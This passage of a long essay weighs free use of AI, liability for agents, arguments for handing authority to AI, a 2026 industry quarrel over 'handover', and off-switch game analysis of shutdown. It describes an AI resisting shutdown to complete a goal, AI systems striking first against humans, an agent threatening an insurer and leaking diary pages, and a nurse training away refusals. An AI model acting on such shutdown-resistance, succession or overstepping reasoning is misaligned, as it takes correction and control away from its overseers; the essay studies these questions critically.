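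Some defenders of free use argue from property rights that people may run what they like on a computer they own. Montana has passed a right-to-compute law that, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, would protect people's ability to access and use computational resources. But most people use AI on a company's computers, where property rights favour the company. If the company's chatbot won't write a horror story, the customer can complain or go elsewhere, but can't claim a right based on owning the computer.

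Another argument rests on free expression, since people use AI to write, read and find things out. *Freedom First*, from The Advocates for Self-Government, warns that rules requiring official approval of AI outputs would conflict with the free-speech protections of the US Constitution's First Amendment, and adds that the law already covers fraud and discrimination by machine. It also says that AI systems "generate speech" and can make editorial decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a tool, because a thing without a will has no opinions to express. The argument would be stronger if it treated the speech as the user's and added that readers have an interest in reading it. A ban on typewriters, for example, would restrict their owners' speech even though typewriters themselves have no right to free speech.

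### Code as speech

Computer code may itself be a form of expression. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The US government classed such software as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court held that source code is speech. An appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, largely because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another and officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The panel's opinion is well known, but it is not binding precedent because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place.

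Its reasoning applies only partly to AI. A researcher who publishes the code for training a model is doing much the same as Bernstein did. But hardly anyone reads a file of several billion learned numbers to find out what its author thinks, and a person who runs the file at home isn't publishing anything. The law professor Eugene Volokh explained on a Lawfare podcast that once something falls under the First Amendment, courts first ask whether the government is restricting it for what it communicates or for some unrelated reason. A ban on explaining how to train a model would be the first kind of restriction, and a limit on a data centre's noise would be the second. Mark and Scher conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the Constitution significantly constrains the licensing of models, but they say only that the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection"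 for a model's algorithms or outputs.

Encryption is also the favourite precedent of those who defend free use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), in which Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson, describes how US officials restricted the export of encryption because they feared criminals would use it to hide their messages. Officials also proposed a way for the government to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of one algorithm on T-shirts. The government eventually gave way, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. One precedent doesn't establish a general rule, though, and the same essay describes how terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept much more surveillance by the FBI.

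### Who has to prove what

Often nobody knows whether a new use of AI will do harm, and the harm principle doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer asks whether innovators must get officials' approval before they release something new or may generally go ahead and experiment. He favours letting them go ahead, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict them. He calls the opposite rule the precautionary principle. A bill in Hawaii openly adopted that rule, according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, and would have required anyone undertaking an innovation to show that it causes no harm.

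The burden of proof can decide the matter by itself. Suppose a new AI tool is worth $2,000 a year to its user, and it has some chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to other people. The use is worth allowing if the chance is below the break-even point:

$2,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.2%

Now suppose the best available evidence puts the chance between 0.05% and 0.5%. The expected damage is between $500 and $5,000 a year. The user can't prove that the tool is worth the risk, and the government can't prove that it isn't. Although everybody agrees about the facts, the tool is legal under Thierer's rule and illegal under Hawaii's.

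Thierer defends his rule by arguing that people learn to make things safe by using them. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* he says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, all of which were dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error. He told the Manhattan Institute that if policy starts from fear of the worst outcomes, the best ones will never happen. The losses are also hard to see, because nobody misses an invention that a licensing office prevented. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on his critique. It accepts that lawmakers are sometimes sensible to act on new technology, but argues that their instinct to legislate more often "outruns its justification".

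He allows exceptions. The R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* quotes him as saying that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic", and he names weaponised robots as a genuinely harmful technology. If he means that a harm must meet all five conditions, the list is too demanding. Suppose the tool in the example could cause $1 billion of damage. Even at the lowest estimate of 0.05%, the expected damage is $500,000 a year, or 250 times what the tool is worth to its user, so the harm is worth preventing even though it is very improbable.

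Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the percentages. They argue that nobody can properly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, it matters even more who bears the burden of proof. The two sides also disagree about what would count as proof, because neither has a widely shared definition of technological harm, as the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes.

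### A model at home

Suppose a retired nurse downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on thirty years of her diaries so that she can ask it about her life. It keeps refusing to discuss the doses of her heart medicine, so she trains it to stop refusing. She keeps the computer offline and doesn't share the model with anyone.

Every argument for free use applies to the nurse. The model does nothing until she asks it something. She owns the computer, and her questions are about as private as her diary. If the model's answer about a dose is wrong, she is the one who suffers. Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, but that if the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the decision is his. By the same reasoning, the developer might have to warn the nurse that the model makes mistakes about medicines, but nobody could forbid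 her to ask.

A law against removing a model's safeguards would forbid what she has done. To enforce it, officials would have to know what she runs on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. They would need to search homes or have manufacturers build monitoring into the machines, and either seems far worse than anything she is likely to do with her diaries. The case for freedom of use is strongest here, because restricting her would take away a good deal of liberty and privacy and protect nobody else.

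Small changes to the story weaken the case for leaving her free. If her diaries describe her patients' illnesses, the patients have an interest in what she does with the model. If she publishes the altered model, strangers can use it for purposes she never considered, and she can't take it back. If she sells it as a medical adviser, she is engaged in trade, which Mill would let society regulate.

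### When other people are at risk

A supporter of regulation can accept the harm principle and still use it to argue against free use. Mill wrote that a definite risk of damage to others was enough for an action to lose the protection of liberty. The nurse doesn't want to hurt anyone, but the method she used to stop her model from refusing could help someone else make a poison or break into a hospital's computers.

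Mill considered a similar problem, the sale of poisons. He thought the state would be right to ban poison if people used it only for murder, but people also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He accepted warning labels and a requirement that sellers record the buyer's name and stated purpose. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get.

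Applied to AI, this would permit warnings, and perhaps a register of people who download the most dangerous models, but not a licence for every user. That is more regulation than many defenders of free use would like. The comparison with poison isn't perfect, because a model file doesn't run out and can be copied. A register would record the first download but miss every copy people made from it.

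Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting a tool mostly burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm. They count this as one of three features of an extraordinary intervention. The others are that the government acts on harms it only anticipates, and that it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also say that even with information from a model, a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can obstruct him at those stages without interfering with anyone's computer.

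Resilience would be a stronger reply if governments were building it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government's efforts so far have been underwhelming. Until those defences exist, they are a poor reason to do without a restriction. So the objection succeeds in principle, and nobody who accepts the harm principle can rule out every restriction on private use. How much restriction the objection justifies depends on evidence about what open-weight models add to criminals' abilities.

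### An agent left to work alone

The other objection is that some AI systems are barely tools any more, because they can act without their user's direction. Suppose the nurse connects her model to the internet, gives it her email account and bank card, tells it to sort out an insurance claim, and goes to bed. By morning it may have threatened the insurer with a lawsuit and sent it forty pages of her diary, neither of which she chose to do. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes agents as acting independently, often with little or no human oversight, and producing results that neither their developers nor the people who deploy them can fully anticipate.

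Some lawyers think this exaggerates how new the problem is. An article in Lawfare argues that today's agents may resemble traditional products more than people assume, and that existing law on negligence and defective products could cover them with some adjustments. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, warns that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead courts. She argues that the harm comes from applications of the technology, that many people's conduct contributes to it, and that the real difficulty is tracing those contributions.

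These replies show that the law can cope with agents, but they don't show that an agent is as harmless as a hammer. Dogs also act unattended and surprise their owners, and the law deals with them partly by requiring leads. The objection applies even if the nurse's agent has no will, because it can write to strangers and spend money while she is asleep and can't stop it. Her offline model could hurt only her, so she loses much of her claim to be left alone when she connects it to other people.

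The nurse also has to answer for what the model does. If the machine has no will, it can't be to blame, and somebody who says "the AI did it" has left out the person who used it. Samuel would have looked for the intention in the programmer, but he both wrote and used his checkers program. Here the developer supplied a general-purpose model, while the nurse removed its refusals, gave it her card and told it what to achieve, so the purpose was hers. If she tells the government that the model is only her tool, she can't then tell the insurer that it acted on its own.

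The security expert Bruce Schneier applies the same reasoning to companies. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability*, he writes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for errors in summaries it hires people to write. If it could escape liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its writers even if the AI made more mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI both made and ran the agents.

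The user isn't always the right person to hold responsible. The policy organisation interface points out that British law on self-driving cars protects the user from civil claims and makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for how the car drives, on the ground that someone with no effective control shouldn't be at fault. This moves responsibility from one person to another, and none of it goes to the car. It also places responsibility with whoever has control. A passenger in a sealed car has changed nothing about how it drives, whereas the nurse retrained her model and decided what it could reach. There may be harms for which nobody had enough control or foresight to be fairly blamed, but the nurse's forty pages aren't among them. If she wanted the manufacturer to answer for the agent's mistakes, she could have used a locked product and accepted its refusals.

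## The case for letting AI systems decide

Some people think AI systems should decide independently in certain kinds of work, and a few think machines should one day run nearly everything. Supporters make three separate claims. The first is that refusing to let a better system decide leads to avoidable deaths. The second is that more capable machines may rightly succeed humanity. The third is that people might owe some freedom to machines with interests of their own, or would at least be safer if they granted it.

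Nobody has to accept all three. A surgeon could want robots to perform every heart operation and still think it would be monstrous for them to inherit the Earth. Someone else could want to spare machines from suffering without letting them decide anything.

### When the machine is better at the job

Mills (2026) summarises the argument from competence in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, a report for the news site Axios. Supporters of this argument think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control of work such as curing diseases or averting disasters once AI has proved to be better at it than they are. They argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

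The safety statistics for self-driving cars are encouraging so far. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities, and found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Some suspicion is reasonable because Waymo was evaluating its own cars, and they drove in only a few, mostly sunny cities, but the difference is large. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, modelled the effect of waiting for safer cars. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

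The same reasoning applies to who makes the final decision. Suppose a system and a radiologist read the same 1,000 scans, each of which either shows a tumour or doesn't. The system gets 20 wrong and the radiologist gets 50 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. They disagree on 60 scans, of which the radiologist gets 15 right and the system gets 45 right. If the hospital always sides with the radiologist, it corrects 15 errors but introduces 45, leaving 50 errors instead of 20. Giving her the final decision reduces errors only on kinds of scan where she is right in more than half of their disagreements.

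But the hospital can let the system make the decision on every scan and still keep the power to retire the system. The argument is a reason not to overrule a good system case by case, which human control does not require.

The case for letting AI systems decide also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a better decision. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes and fewer missed tumours, but two well-informed people can disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether a frail patient should spend her last months recovering from an operation. Amodei has accepted a limit of this kind. Mills quotes him as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions.

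### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec went much further in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would carry on its culture without its genes. Like grown children, they would eventually seek their own fortunes while their parents "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people, perhaps including the workings of individual minds. But he wanted people to have a pleasant retirement first, and later suggested paying for it by taxing automated companies.

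Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), defended succession in a 2023 talk. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity can't agree on what should happen because nobody governs it as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that AI systems, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans, and he suggested that people could take pride in them as their offspring.

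The last step is doubtful, since the cleverest people don't run most countries. Even if all four steps are true, they support only a forecast, and expecting an outcome isn't a reason to welcome it.

The case for welcoming succession depends on the comparison with children. Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because they themselves will die anyway, and partly because their children's lives matter. If machines displace people who would otherwise have gone on living, the first reason fails. If the machines feel nothing, the second fails too, and their detailed memories of humanity would offer little comfort.

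Many people who expect succession don't seem to want it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but better than everybody dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there regarded it as one of the better outcomes. They are resigned to it, and would presumably be less so if they thought they could stop it.

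Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects succession. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in a lecture on 22 October 2026 that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. The student paper replied that he could not defend human primacy because he had no compelling account of what makes human life good. This is a fair criticism of an argument from achievement, but people who claim only the right to govern their own lives don't need to have achieved anything or to be better than whatever might replace them.

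### What people might owe to machines

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued for machine rights in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argued that if one being deserves moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain it. An AI could in principle have the same psychological and social traits as a person. Being made of silicon, or having been designed, is not a relevant difference. Some possible AI systems would therefore deserve the same consideration as people.

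This argument is persuasive about possible machines, but it leaves open whether any actual machine has feelings or interests. A chatbot's testimony is weak evidence, because it has learned from human writing and its developers can train it to claim feelings or to deny them. Having interests also doesn't entitle a being to authority over others. A cow's interest in not suffering gives farmers duties towards it, but doesn't entitle the cow to decide how the farm is run. If machines do have interests, the argument might rule out cruelty to them, or the kind of servitude that Wiener called self-contradictory, but it wouldn't justify letting them govern.

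In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein offer a reason for AI rights that doesn't depend on whether the systems have feelings. They consider future systems that strategically pursue goals different from ours. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it. Knowing this, the system would have a reason to strike first, which would give people another reason to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

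Some invented payoffs show how it works. In each pair, people's payoff comes first and the AI system's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

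Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Humans and the systems could then trade. If trade raises the value of peace for each side from 3 to 5, and a surprise attack is still worth only 4, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace isn't guaranteed, though, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

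The argument is weakest on the gains from trade. People can trade with an AI system only while they have something it wants and can't get more easily by taking it. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a stronger producer can gain by leaving some work to a weaker one. That works between countries, but an AI system might value the land and electricity people use more than anything they could sell it. Property rights could also let AI systems gradually buy the power that people had refused to give them. And if a system has no strategic aims, granting it rights gives up some control of it without gaining anything in return.

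### The dispute of November 2026

In a lecture that helped start a public quarrel among AI companies, Ball described an outlook he called the "silent consensus". In the essay version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he writes that people in the industry usually whisper about the end of human primacy or leave it unsaid. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily the company's.

In a post that The Tribune reported on 4 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI. He also opposed a future in which people perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. Amodei, whom Altman didn't name, had raised a similar possibility in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources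 according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

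On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she wrote that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Critics told her that this could lead people to give up free will. She also cited Amodei's public remarks in February that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake, and in 2024 that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. A company slide from several years ago described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

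Amodei denied the charge the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. He treated automating particular tasks as a separate matter and had mixed views on it. He accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its reporting and pointed out that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

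Both accounts could be true, since Mills reported what some Anthropic employees believed and Amodei described his own beliefs. Readers can't check her sources, but executives talking about rivals have reasons to exaggerate, and thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the "top AI executives" in her report were mostly relaying a line from OpenAI. Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading the week before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) complains that he didn't address his earlier remarks, but he did defend one, that fully autonomous weapons might someday be needed to protect democracies, by recalling that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used in them. According to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the US Department of War responded to that refusal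 by designating Claude a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for companies under foreign control.

His complaint about slogans has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unattended. It also applies to Anthropic, which stated in the filing for its share sale that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, according to The Straits Times.

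Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon agreed with Amodei about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed the silent consensus, thezvi notes. Williams was unconvinced. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support handover, but this is one writer's impression, and nobody has surveyed them properly.

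On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests.

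Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability p₁, p₂ and so on, over N words, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a half has a better score of 2. The measure can rank models on the same text, but it is awkward for limiting them relative to people. People were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time (Shlegeris et al., 2022), so AI passed people on this measure years ago. Somebody would still have to decide which score is dangerous. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a company that also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender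 control to it, but the proposal doesn't yet stop anyone because it doesn't set a number.

### Automating a task and governing people

Amodei's distinction works well for his own examples. When a system does a task, people still set its purpose and judge the result. A self-driving car takes over the driving, but the passenger chooses the destination, a legislature makes the traffic rules, and each can change its decision. An AI system that decided where people may travel would be governing them.

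Even a small task can involve governing. Deciding whether one prisoner gets bail is a well-defined task that a system could complete in a second, but it is also an exercise of state power over someone who hasn't agreed to it. Dividing up a society's income, as in the economy Amodei imagined, is governing on almost any definition, even if the system's judgement ultimately derives from human values.

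It is harder to tell whether people are still in control when they automate many harmless tasks at once. A town council might buy one system to forecast tax revenue and others to summarise residents' complaints, inspect roads, draft the budget and advise on how to vote. The councillors would still vote on everything, but on a budget they didn't write, based on figures they didn't collect and complaints they haven't read. If they approve 98 of 100 recommendations, that alone doesn't show who is in charge, because good advice deserves approval. It depends on whether they could recognise the two bad ones, and whether anyone at the town hall could still write a budget without the systems.

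Competition can take that choice away. Ball's essay describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems, and so do their competitors. People could lose control of the economy this way without anyone voting for it, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

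Amodei left decisions about automation to society, governments, companies and individual consumers, and said there should be no single decision-maker. That respects people's freedom, but it also means that nobody is responsible for the total amount of automation. He does recognise this problem in one kind of task, writing software, where he wants limits on AI systems that build their own successors because they could improve too fast for people to control.

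The distinction between a task and a form of government is real, but it doesn't protect people by itself. It holds as long as people keep enough knowledge and independence to set a system's aims and reject its work. Asking only which side of the distinction each new use falls on would not show when people had lost that knowledge and independence.

### Why the best judge might still have no right to rule

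Supporters of handover could accept all this and reply that government by machines would be fine if the machines governed better. People have long made the same argument for rule by the wise. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century has admirers in Silicon Valley, as Hedges and the historian Jill Lepore discuss in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*.

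The philosopher David Estlund divided the argument for rule by experts into three steps: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than the rest which ones these are, and therefore those people should rule. He granted the first two but rejected the third. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he wrote in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it, and that reasonable people won't agree on who is wise.

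John Danaher applied this to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that legitimate public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them. Algorithms can improve a decision while leaving no room for either. Suppose a tax office uses a system to choose whom to audit, and it catches more cheats than the old inspectors did. A shopkeeper asks why it chose her. If the answer is that several million weights produced a high score, neither she nor her member of parliament can argue with it.

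Danaher considered two responses and was pessimistic about both. People could resist by keeping such systems out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits, which might include saved lives. Or they could accommodate the systems, for example by having humans review the results or by enhancing human abilities, but he doubted that this would restore much real participation.

Someone who judges governments only by results will see no threat here. Central banks are a better objection, because few citizens take part in setting interest rates or could follow the calculations. But legislatures write central banks' mandates, the governors have to give reasons that other economists can criticise, and elected politicians can replace them. An AI system could meet similar conditions if people kept the ability to impose them. The worry about being ruled by AI also barely applies to private choices,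 such as a patient's decision to use a robot surgeon.

Dario Amodei wrote that the case against autocracy, that efficiency can't justify sacrificing legitimacy, "applies word for word against governance by AI". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* uses the same principle to criticise him, arguing that nobody voted to build machines that can replace human labour and that a democratic process would have begun by asking. The newsletter accepts that handing over some decisions may make sense where machines get people what they want more effectively, but it distinguishes individuals who choose this for themselves from a few technologists who choose it for everyone, permanently. The objection applies equally to Amodei's rivals, who are building such machines too.

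A country could also vote to hand its government over to AI systems. Mill discussed a similar case, a man who sells himself into slavery, and thought that the principle of freedom can't require that he be free to give up his freedom. A permanent handover would bind people who voted against it and people not yet born, so a vote that could be reversed at the next election would be much easier to defend.

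### Checking a judge who knows more than you do

People can sometimes tell that an expert's reasoning is good without following it. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can count wins to establish that a program plays better than the world champion. Mathematics can be even easier to check. If every step of a proof can be verified, it doesn't matter how strange the mind that produced it is. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Wang thought an "alien mind" had helped to produce it, but the Free Press Journal reports that the work has passed several computer checks.

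Counting takes longer when failures are rare. If human drivers kill someone at a rate of r per mile, the chance that a car with the same death rate would complete n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, its makers need to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation in 2016 with the American rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause, on average, fewer than one death over the 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study. That study is therefore good evidence about injuries but provides little evidence about deaths.

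An AI system's decisions are much harder to judge in government. A country may face a decision about nuclear war once in a generation. Its citizens disagree about what counts as a good economy or a fair tax, and they never see what would have happened under another policy. Twenty years of excellent decisions about roads might give them little reason to trust a system with an army.

According to thezvi, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants well-behaved AI systems to monitor others so that people can stay in control. This should help with mistakes that a second system would recognise. But systems that learned from similar data may share a blind spot, and people would also have to verify the monitor. The competence argument is therefore strongest where results are frequent and easy to judge, and weakest for the large decisions that the most ambitious supporters of handover want AI systems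 to make.

### Whether people could take the decision back

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his analysis for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China the supreme power, far beyond their understanding or influence. It would also make Americans richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, but they could never undo it. He thinks the hopes of AI's inventors amount to a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

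Permanence can turn a good bet into a bad one. Suppose a country considers letting an AI system run part of its government for 20 years. There is a 70% chance that the system does well and adds 10 units of benefit a year, and a 30% chance that it does badly and costs 30 a year. If people can notice the failure and take control back after one year, the expected benefit is

0.7 × (20 × 10) − 0.3 × 30 = 140 − 9 = 131

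If they can't take it back, it is

0.7 × (20 × 10) − 0.3 × (20 × 30) = 140 − 180 = −40

The system is equally good in both cases. With a 10% chance of failure, even the permanent arrangement would come out ahead, at 120, so irreversibility doesn't rule out every handover. But a permanent handover requires much better evidence, which is particularly hard to get for government.

Keeping a legal right to take control back may not be enough. Dean Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed the willing cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. If machines do the fighting and administration, and data centres supply the revenue, the public loses the leverage that made its rights worth something. A constitution might still allow people to dismiss the system, but they might be unable to use that right, just as a hospital might have the authority to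 switch off software it can no longer work without.

thezvi doubts that AI companies have any stable alternative. He thinks that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence ends in some form of handover, or in something worse, and that the only exception is not to build it. This may underestimate arrangements nobody has tried yet, and it applies to superintelligence rather than to a system that reads scans. A hospital can cancel its contract and retrain its radiologists. With a system clever enough to run a country, whether people could take the decision back would also depend on whether the system let them.

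## Whether a system that learns will accept correction

A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct or any will of its own. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch coffee, and it picks whatever course is most likely to succeed. Its chances are better if nobody can reach its off switch because, as Stuart Russell has pointed out, it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

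That argument is about an ideal agent that pursues one goal as well as it can. Real systems may not be much like this agent, and designers may be able to remove the incentive. Researchers have studied this by proving theorems about simplified agents and by ordering real models to stop.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for her but isn't certain what that is, as in Russell's proposal for machines without fixed objectives.

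If the human always judges correctly, deferring to her is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. She allows the action if it would help her and stops it if it would harm her, so the robot benefits from her knowledge. This works only because her decision is evidence about the action. A lightning strike that cuts the power at random gives no such evidence, so the robot would have a good reason to protect itself from lightning.

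People make mistakes, though. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability e. Acting at once is worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and she rightly allows it, loses 10 when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it, and otherwise gets 0:

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

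When p is at least one half, deferring is better as long as e is below 1 − p. (When p is lower, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, so deferring is better as long as e is below p.)

| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 10% of the time | Defer, human errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
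| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

A robot that is 60% sure its action is right has a reason to defer to any human who errs less than 40% of the time. At 95%, it has this reason only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. So with a human who errs 10% of the time, the robot defers when it is 60% or 80% sure, but does better by acting at once when it is 95% sure. As the robot learns and becomes more certain, this reason to defer weakens, even though the human is just as reliable as before.

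If the robot's 95% is accurate, the human is better off when the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose it calculates a 95% chance that an action is good, when such actions are good only 60% of the time. It acts at once and earns 2 points on average, when deferring to the same fallible human would have earned 5. A learning system can easily become overconfident in this way, for example if it gained its confidence in conditions that no longer hold.

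My example treats people as equally error-prone whatever the stakes.

In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 10% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 1.2% of the time when 20 are. That would make an AI's deference more reliable where it matters most, but the assumption is optimistic for AI, because a disastrous plan can also be the hardest to understand.

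Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot always unsure. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and a robot that is less certain than it should be keeps bringing poor plans to its owner. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that won't let people switch it off and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

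The game also gives the robot no source of information except the human's decision, whereas an AI agent with a web browser has many others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

### What interruptions teach a learner

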